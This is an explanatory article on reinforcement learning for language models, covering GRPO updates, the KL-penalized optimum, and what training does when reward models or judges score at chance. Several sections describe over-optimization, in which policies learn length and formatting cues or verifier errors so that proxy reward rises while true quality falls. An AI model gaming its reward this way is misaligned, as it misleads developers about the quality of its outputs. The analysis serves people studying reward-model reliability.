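# What policy optimization does where the reward model is effectively guessing

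## How a reward model steers training, and what it means for it to guess

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages of training a language model. By then, the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training is called the *policy*, and the system that scores it is called the *reward model*. There are three quite different kinds of reward model. A learned preference model is a neural network trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better. A language-model judge is another language model instructed to grade answers. An automatic checker, or verifier, runs a mechanical test, such as comparing a final number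 with an answer key or running code against unit tests.

Developers want good answers, but they can only optimize a score, the *proxy reward*, which stands in for the quality they want, the *true reward*. How closely the two agree varies from prompt to prompt. A reward model may rank answers well on most inputs and do no better than chance on others, but the training algorithm still uses the score it receives for every answer. Whether the policy then stays the same, drifts, picks up habits of style or gets worse depends a good deal on what the guessing consists of. To see why, we need to look at how the update uses a score.

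### From scores to updates

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes training as a cycle that repeats over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of it into four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, to the same prompt x.
2. The reward model gives each answer yᵢ a score rᵢ.
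3. The algorithm turns each score into an *advantage* Aᵢ, which measures how the answer did relative to the rest of its group.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's weights, θ, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The last step is the policy-gradient update:

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Here π(yᵢ|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer yᵢ to prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The learning rate η scales every step. The sign of the advantage determines whether the step makes yᵢ more or less likely, and its magnitude scales the step for that answer.

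The formula for the advantage differs between algorithms. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

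Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline, such as an average score, leaves the expected update unchanged and makes the update less noisy, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer. Dividing by the standard deviation, a step known as *group normalization*, does change the expected update, because it discards the scale of the scores. Four answers with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 get the same advantages as four answers with scores of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001.

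Suppose the policy answers a maths problem eight times, and a checker gives two answers a 1 and six a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two accepted answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six rejected ones about −0.58. If all eight answers had received the same mark, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the policy nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0-or-1 rewards the whole update for a prompt reduces to

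σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where k is the number of answers that got a 1, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average gradient directions of the answers with a 1 and of those with a 0. The update points from the low-scored answers to the high-scored ones, and σ, the standard deviation of the marks, is its multiplier.

Bay and Yearick describe answers as correct or incorrect, but the algebra uses only the checker's marks. If the checker marks answers by flipping a coin, most groups split fairly evenly, and σ is largest when the split is even. With groups of eight, the multiplier averages 93% of its maximum. Uninformative marks therefore produce updates with a near-maximal multiplier, in directions unrelated to quality.

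The basic version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* scores only finished answers and gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer the same advantage. Stylistic choices, such as an opening pleasantry or bullet points, therefore get the same push as the decisive line of algebra. Over many groups, the pushes on irrelevant tokens should cancel, as long as those tokens appear equally often in high-scored and low-scored answers. If answers with the pleasantry tend to score higher or lower than those without it, the pushes on it don't cancel, and training changes how often the model uses it.

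### The KL penalty and the end point of training

Many training recipes add a brake. Let π₀ be the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The algorithm then maximizes

(average score of the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty.

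This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's score divided by β, then divides by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. Writing out the definition of KL(π ‖ π*) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for any policy π. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a similar argument and traces the result back to control theory and statistical physics, well before language models.

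The solution is easiest to read as odds. For two answers a and b to one prompt,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Only the difference between the scores matters, so a reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount does no damage there. The effect of a given difference depends on β. A lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4 when β is 0.1, and by about 1.2 when β is 1. The result also depends on how likely each answer is under the reference model, even where the scores are wrong. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, and a rare answer needs a large lead to become common.

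Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the tied answers if there are several. They point out that this holds even for a reward that captures human preferences perfectly.

Training without the penalty is no longer unusual. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training lists 2026 recipes for tool-using models that have dropped it, among them GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. Even without the penalty, the policy's movement is somewhat limited, because training stops after a finite number of steps and a policy that learns from its own samples tends to settle on solutions near its starting point. The exponential formula also assumes perfect optimization of the raw scores, whereas GRPO uses normalized scores, so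 GRPO's end point may differ slightly. The formula is still the best simple guide to the direction in which a set of scores moves the policy.

### Pair accuracy and Youden's J

The usual measure of a reward model's quality is *pair accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. Chance is 50%. A *region at chance* is a set of inputs on which pair accuracy is about 50%, regardless of accuracy on the whole test set.

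*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines accuracy as the share of pairs on which the difference in proxy reward has the same sign as the difference in true reward.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which pairs of answers it is tested on, so it can be at chance in a region for one policy but not for another. Benchmarks use stored answers, often from other models, while training applies the reward model to whatever the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues warn that a benchmark figure can mislead when the two sets of answers differ a lot.

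The other is that pair accuracy counts only whether the two scores are in the right order, not how far apart they are. In learned preference models, the size of the gap has a meaning. Most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). Equal scores predict a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 for a predicts about 95%. Chance-level pair accuracy doesn't show whether a model predicts something near 50–50 for every pair or makes confident predictions, half of which are wrong.

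For checkers and judges that return only yes or no, the standard measure is *Youden's J*, the true-positive rate (the share of right answers accepted) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted). A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and a negative J means it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

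Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that developers should choose a language-model judge by J rather than plain accuracy, because plain accuracy depends on how common each kind of answer is. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the test items are positives, and the judge with the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) has the lower J (0.49 against 0.61). A judge that labeled every item in that set negative would be right about 92% of the time but have a J of zero. On hard prompts, where nearly every answer is wrong, a checker can therefore have a respectable accuracy even if it is guessing.

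J also converts to the 50% scale. Collot and colleagues note that (J + 1)/2 is the *balanced accuracy*, the average of the checker's success rates on right and on wrong answers. This also equals the pair accuracy if one draws a right and a wrong answer at random and counts a tie as half a success. Razin and colleagues count a tie as a failure, which suits fine-grained scores better than yes-or-no marks. J is zero exactly when the pair accuracy, counted the first way, is 50%.

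### Three ways to be at chance

The first possibility is that the scores barely differ, so the order of the answers depends on the third decimal place. Under the KL-penalized objective, these small gaps have almost no effect, because the exponential of a number near zero is close to one. Low reward variance also slows learning. Group normalization removes this protection because it rescales any nonzero spread to the same size.

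*Fresh noise* is random error that the reward model draws anew each time it scores an answer. A judge that samples its verdict can behave like this, passing an answer once and failing the same answer later. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise in a checker as error that depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the prompt or anything else about the answer. The checker's false-positive and false-negative rates therefore stay constant throughout training. No type of wrong answer is more likely to pass than any other, so the policy has nothing to learn from these errors. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the scores. When J is zero, so is this gap, and the policy undergoes only *neutral drift*, movement that favours no answer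 on average.

A *fixed error* is a wrong score that the same answer to the same prompt receives every time. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic, such as when a checker accepts a wrong answer because it contains a certain keyword or comes close to the right number. A *cue* is a surface feature that many answers can share, such as length, formatting or a stock phrase. Fixed errors become dangerous when they follow a cue, because the policy can then produce more of it. This changes the error rates, so Egashira and colleagues hold that a checker's average error rate at the start does not determine how training turns out.

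Real reward models mix all three. A judge may prefer long answers, score the same answer differently from one reading to the next, and hardly distinguish the candidates on some prompts. Averaging many scores of the same answer would remove the fresh noise but not the preference for length.

### Four answers scored by length

We can infer little from a pair accuracy of 50%, as a small example shows. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, two right and two wrong, and the reference model writes each a quarter of the time. The reward model scores only length, at one point per hundred words. Pair accuracy counts only the four pairs with one right and one wrong answer, because two right answers have no correct order, and neither do two wrong ones.

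In the first case, the right answers have 400 and 100 words, and the wrong answers have 300 and 200. The 400-word answer scores higher than both wrong answers, and the 100-word answer scores lower than both. Pair accuracy is therefore two out of four, or 50%, and a right answer gets the top score.

In the second case, the right answers have 300 and 200 words, and the wrong ones have 400 and 100. Each right answer scores higher than the 100-word answer and lower than the 400-word one. Pair accuracy is again 50%, but a wrong answer now gets the top score.

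The KL-penalized optimal policy differs between the two cases. With β at 1, the answers of 400, 300, 200 and 100 words have probabilities of about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The table compares these results with those for near-equal scores and fresh noise.

| What the score follows | Scores of the right answers | Scores of the wrong answers | Pair accuracy | Share of right answers at the optimum (β = 1) |
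|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, longest answer right | 4 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 50% | 68% |
| Length, longest answer wrong | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 50% | 32% |
| Length, with gaps a thousand times smaller | 0.004 and 0.001 | 0.003 and 0.002 | 50% | 50% |
| Fresh noise | random, same average | random, same average | 50% | 50% |

A weaker penalty widens the gap between the two cases. With β at 0.5, the right answers' share is 87% in the first case and 13% in the second, and with no penalty it is 100% and 0%. A strong penalty nearly closes the gap, with shares of 51% and 49% when β is 5. Chance-level accuracy therefore does not determine the outcome. When the errors are fixed, much depends on which answer the reward model ranks highest, and pair accuracy gives that answer no special weight. The harmful second case is a small example of what Lambert and others call over-optimization, in which the proxy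 reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Early in training, there would be little sign of how the two cases will differ. In both, the GRPO advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, from the longest answer to the shortest. The advantages of the two right answers add up to zero, and so do those of the two wrong answers. If each answer's probability changes separately, a small first step makes the policy wordier and leaves the share of right answers almost unchanged. The two cases differ only later, once the 400-word answer has become common.

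By then the reward model's accuracy has also changed, even though the model itself has not, because it is scoring different answers. If right and wrong answers are drawn as often as the trained policy writes them, with β at 1, the same length rule ranks 95% of the pairs correctly in the first case and 5% in the second.

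## Where reward models and judges are at chance

Many real reward models behave partly like a rule that scores only length, though no developer would train a policy on such a rule. RM-Bench, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built to separate the substance of an answer from its style, shows this most clearly. Its first scores are out of date, but its division of accuracy into regions is still useful.

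Each RM-Bench prompt comes with a right answer and a wrong one. In maths and code, both are attempts by the same language model, GPT-4o, and an answer key or unit tests decide which is which. In chat, the researchers prompted the model to slip factual errors into good answers. A fourth domain, safety, pairs helpful answers with refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing three right versions with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

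- On the *easy* split, the right answer has the richer style.
- On the *normal* split, both answers have the same style.
- On the *hard* split, the wrong answer has the richer style.

A learned preference model's score can depend very little on whether an answer is correct. One such model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

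Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall score at the time, ranked 89.0% of easy pairs correctly, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that the last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. It is near 50% only because it averages four domains, and the model was not close to guessing in any of them. Hard accuracy was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so in these domains the model usually picked the wrong answer with the better presentation. Since the average is unweighted, accuracy on hard safety pairs must have been about 93%, apparently because the difference between refusing and complying was too obvious for style to hide.

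### Chance and below chance

A reward model that guessed would score about 50% on all three splits. One that judged only by length and formatting would score 100% on the easy split and 0% on the hard split. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore a sign that a model is consistently following a misleading cue. Its verdicts still contain usable information, since reversing the Skywork model's verdicts on hard maths pairs would give 72% accuracy, while reversing random guesses would leave accuracy at about 50%.

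Averaging over the splits can hide how a reward model treats style. Three of the reward models that Liu and colleagues tested average about 51% accuracy in maths, but each treats style differently. All three belong to the Tulu 2.5 family and differ in size, training data or method. One is a policy trained with direct preference optimization, which can also serve as a reward model.

| Reward model, maths pairs only | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
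|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 88.1% | 50.9% | 13.9% | 51.0% |
| 70B, trained on a mixture of preference data | 54.4% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| 13B, direct preference optimization on HH-RLHF data | 38.0% | 50.6% | 64.7% | 51.1% |

If style decided 74% of the comparisons in the first row and a coin flip decided the rest, accuracy would be 87% on the easy split, 50% on the normal split and 13% on the hard split. Each of these is within about a point of the measured figure. A model guessing on 529 maths problems would rarely score more than about 4 points from 50%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the easy and hard results.

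The second model is close to guessing and at most slightly favours richer style, but we can't rule out systematic errors based on some cue other than length and Markdown. The third scores short, plain answers higher. Neither the first nor the third can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when the style is equal, but training on the first would tend to make a policy's maths answers longer and more heavily formatted, and training on the third would tend to make them shorter.

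Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) give more direct evidence in *Patterning in Practice* that style preference drives the hard-split failures. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset, and it scored 42.4% on the hard split. They then estimated how each training pair affected each split, reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and retrained. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, a trade that was partly by design. Accuracy on the normal split changed by only 1.5 points, so the model had lost part of its preference for style while its ability to recognize a right answer had barely changed.

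The preference for longer answers probably starts in the data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

### Newer scores, by split and by domain

*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) reports results on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively better. The paper's learned preference model, also called AdaJudge, combines several ways of condensing an answer into one score, whereas most reward models compute the score from the last token. The table compares two AdaJudge models with two Skywork models from 2024.

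| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench knowledge | JudgeBench reasoning | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 59.1% | 64.3% | 76.8% | 50.0% |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 89.6% | 75.4% | 50.0% | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| AdaJudge, Phi-3.5-mini | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 54.6% | 66.3% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
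| AdaJudge, Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 58.4% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |

A higher overall score can hide a stronger preference for style. With Phi as the base model, AdaJudge had higher overall accuracy on RM-Bench than an ordinary reward model (59.8% versus 58.0%), but lower hard accuracy (21.1% versus 34.7%).

The two 50.0% scores on JudgeBench coding are weak evidence of performance at chance. Every coding score that Miao and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests that the set has only 42 pairs. With so few pairs, a guessing model could easily score anywhere between 35% and 65%, and so could a model with some skill.

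Better reward models than these exist. Wang and colleagues report that a newer series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, is the most resistant to length and formatting on RM-Bench. But the 2026 figures show that training on ordinary preference data still produces below-chance accuracy on hard pairs.

A reward model can also improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. In a second version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues chose the weights separately for each domain. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but the score on RewardBench 2, a broader test that includes chat, reasoning and safety, fell by 4.3. The overall score on either benchmark doesn't show which inputs got worse.

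Some regions where reward models guess depend more on the user than on the topic. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular person's stated requirements. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three domains, though it had also written the answers. PAL, a method for learning individual preferences, scored 48.8%, 49.3% and 51.5%, all within sampling error of 50%. The test may be partly responsible for these scores, because Ma and colleagues had to adapt PAL to data with only one question per user. Still, this is one of the few results here that look like chance in every domain.

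### Rubric items that divide the judges

For open-ended tasks, developers often score answers against a rubric, a list of requirements that a language-model judge checks off. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges check individual requirements, such as keeping to a specified format or staying in an assigned role.

Four judges first assessed a large pool of items, and those on which all four agreed were discarded. The judges then examined each remaining item more closely. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and the item went into the hard set only if the two models reached the same verdict. This left 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard items.

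Across the 12 judges tested on the hard set, balanced accuracy ranged from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, dropped from 84.4% on easy items to 56.0% on hard ones, which lowered its Youden's J from 0.69 to 0.12. On two of the four types of instruction in the hard set, its balanced accuracy was about chance, at 48.5% and 49.5%.

These numbers warrant caution for three reasons. o3 helped set the labels, which probably raises its own score. Scores on the hard set are low partly because it contains only items on which capable judges disagreed. And people who checked a sample of 160 items from both sets agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

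A cheaper grading prompt can also bring a judge close to chance on items it would otherwise grade well. On a sample of easy and hard items, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it checked one item at a time and reasoned before answering, but 63.4% when it checked the whole list at once without reasoning. For instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, the scores were 83.5% and 56.1%.

### Hard problems and stronger policies

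*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways that a problem's difficulty affects a judge. Fifteen language models each solved problems and judged all the models' solutions without an answer key. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could count how often each judge accepted a wrong solution and how often it rejected a correct one. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

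Judges rejected more right answers on harder problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that 49.0% of right answers were rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. The main reason seems to be that a judge often works out its own solution and compares the answer with it. If the judge's solution is wrong, a right answer looks like a mistake. In the GPT-4o judgements that Zhou and colleagues analysed, 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems contained an error of this kind.

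A judge that accepts answers matching its own and rejects the rest can score below chance even if style doesn't affect its verdicts. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options and the judge always settles on the same wrong one. It rejects every right answer, so its true-positive rate is 0. It also accepts the wrong answer that matches its own and rejects the other. If the two wrong answers are equally common, the true-negative rate is 50%, balanced accuracy is 25% and J is −0.5. With ten options, the same reasoning gives a balanced accuracy of 44%, because most wrong answers no longer match the judge's. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance accuracy on hard reasoning questions with three or four options, but not on ten-option questions or open-ended maths.

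The rate at which judges caught wrong answers, by contrast, showed no clear trend with difficulty but fell sharply as the model writing the answers got stronger. When judging maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. J can never exceed the true-negative rate, so for Qwen3-32B's answers it was at most 0.17, and balanced accuracy was at most 58.5%. For fairness, the comparison included only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake.

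Weak models contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or omit the final answer, and a judge can spot these errors without understanding the problem. Strong models' wrong answers contain fewer of these surface errors. More often, they carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, through an otherwise coherent argument. Judges that reason at length before deciding also caught fewer of the stronger models' errors, although their decline was less steep.

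The fall from 68% to 17% is between two different models, not two stages of one policy's training, but there is good reason to expect something similar as a policy improves. Suppose a judge catches 90% of careless errors and 10% of subtle ones, and 80% of a policy's wrong answers are careless at the start. The judge then rejects 74% of wrong answers. If training removes most of the careless errors, so that they make up only 10% of those that remain, the judge rejects 18%, because most of the remaining errors are the subtle ones it usually misses.

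Automatic checkers also have weak regions, but most of these are well above chance. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in maths but only 35% to 58% in general science, mostly because they fail to recognize unusual notation. At least 99% of the maths answers they accept are right. One exception is a checking program that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, so its verdict can't distinguish a right answer from that kind of near miss.

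### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Nearly all these error rates come from fixed sets of answers, not from a policy's changing output. Gupta and Joshi suspect that such tests understate how often a policy will produce wrong answers that pass and that it can learn to repeat, but they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. Trained models can also mislead human graders. A reward model's estimates of its uncertainty only partly show where it is guessing.

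*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well benchmark accuracy predicts the performance of the policy that comes out of training. The study used ten reward models, each trained on data with a different share of labels flipped at random. It treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. For each proxy, it compared the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the true reward.

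Reward model accuracy predicted the ranking of the results moderately well. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, and 0.61 for PPO training. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

The results for separate regions are less encouraging. For maths prompts, the correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.61 with best-of-n sampling but only about 0.15 with PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. If so, a low score in one region isn't enough to predict the outcome in that region.

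Testing a reward model on the policy's own answers made little difference in this experiment. When the test answers came from the starting policy, the correlation rose slightly to 0.65 for PPO and fell to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling. This is only a partial test, because the starting policy's answers don't include the ones that the policy discovers later in training. The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more than which model had written them. For PPO, the most predictive pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one. That fits the four-answer example, in which the outcome depended on which answer got the top score.

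The setting was artificial because all ten reward models started from the same Llama 3 model and differed only in random label errors. If all ten shared a preference for long answers, the experiment would have counted it as part of the true reward. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of real PPO training and found a correlation of 0.55, against 0.21 for an older benchmark without style controls. But they compared only four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

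## Near-equal and freshly random scores: stalling and drift

Where a reward model does no better than chance, near-equal scores tend to leave the policy unchanged, while freshly random scores move it in no consistent direction. Some training algorithms remove this difference.

### Near-equal scores stall the policy

How far a set of scores can move the policy depends on the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. Razin and colleagues point out that it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers, y and y′, drawn independently from the policy:

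Var[r] = ½ · E[(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))²]

Reward variance weights each answer by how often the policy writes it. A reward model that sharply separates excellent answers from terrible ones can therefore still produce low reward variance for a policy that writes neither.

In their central theorem, Razin and colleagues prove that the time it takes for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They start from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks as reward variance falls, then show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the policy can't quickly reach a place where the slope is steep.

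The theorem holds for any reward function, including the true reward with its sign reversed. So the same minimum applies to a fall in true reward, and near-equal scores protect a policy from getting worse as much as they keep it from improving.

Suppose the policy chooses between two answers, writing A with probability p and B otherwise, and A always scores Δ higher than B. Let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds, or *logit*, of A. The average score rises with z at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ, so a policy that follows this gradient takes a hundred times as long to make the same progress when the gap is 0.01 as when it is 1. The reward variance, p(1 − p)Δ², is then ten thousand times smaller, for which the theorem guarantees a slowdown of at least about 22 times, though the real delay can be much longer.

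The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. A more important limit for regions where the reward model is at chance is that V is an average over all training prompts. If scores are nearly equal in one region and well spread elsewhere, V is not small, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy stays put in that region.

### What happened with squeezed scores

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. An existing preference model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five learned preference models on its rankings, varying the share of training prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly but barely separated the answers. All the scores were on a common scale, so the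 variances in this selection are comparable:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Pair accuracy, policy's own answers | Pair accuracy, stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

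Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. But over longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

Across the six reward models, reward variance correlated with the gain after one pass at 0.98 for the proxy reward and 0.83 for the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward, partly because one of only six models was perfectly accurate but designed to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain in true reward, at 0.94.

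A wide spread of scores does not by itself make a reward model good. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and its proxy reward rose the most. The true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

### Group normalization removes the stall

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers in the group but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.5025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0043, so GRPO gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth +1.73, the same advantages it would give for scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

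Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This barely reduces the advantages unless the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. With a constant of 0.0001, the top advantage in this example falls only from 1.73 to 1.69. If the lead were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would fall to 0.52. The advantages are guaranteed to be zero only when the scores are exactly tied.

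Normalization also makes the KL penalty less effective at limiting how far the policy shifts between nearly tied answers. Suppose two answers are equally likely, one always scores 0.01 higher, and β is 1. With raw scores, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer 50.25% of the time. With scores normalized in groups of four, the average update toward that answer balances the penalty only when the answer's share reaches about 84%, whatever the size of its lead. On near-ties, GRPO can therefore end up far from the policy given by the exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum.

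Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops the division and keeps the subtraction. In the four-answer example, its advantages are −0.0025 and +0.0075, a hundredth of what scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give. But it also learns slowly from small gaps that are correct.

The effect of GRPO's amplification depends on what causes the hundredth-of-a-point difference in scores. If the difference follows answer length, GRPO trains the policy on length at full strength, whereas a random difference adds new noise to each update at the same strength.

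### With fresh noise, the average push is zero

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines random-reward training as the usual training procedure with scores that no longer indicate whether an answer is right. Rad and colleagues treat random rewards as one point on a scale of checker error rates, and their model gives the average direction of training at each point.

Let p now be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, and let the checker return 0 or 1. The average push on p follows in three steps:

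1. The starting point is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers, which is J/σ, with σ the standard deviation of the scores.
2. Let z be the log-odds of a wrong answer. Writing a wrong answer moves z by 1 − p times its advantage, and writing a right one moves it by −p times its advantage. The average over both is −p(1 − p)J/σ.
3. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

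With a learning rate of η, the result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

The share of wrong answers falls if J is positive and grows if J is negative. At J = 0 the right-hand side is zero for every p. The average push is then zero however lenient the checker is, whether it accepts 50% or 90% of all answers at random.

Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, using unit tests to check each program. To simulate checkers with chosen error rates, they flipped the test results at random, with a new draw for every program. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, ran 1,410 steps (two passes through the data) and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try.

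| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

At J = 0 the model gained 0.6 points, or about four problems out of 594, which is close to the predicted lack of change. Random rewards have raised test scores far more in some other experiments, and neutral drift cannot explain gains that large.

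The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for a checker so close to chance, and the random flips may not be the only cause. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, and that their software gave a zero to any answer over the length limit. Right answers that were cut off would then lower J further. This fixed, length-dependent error may have made the fall steeper than random flips alone would.

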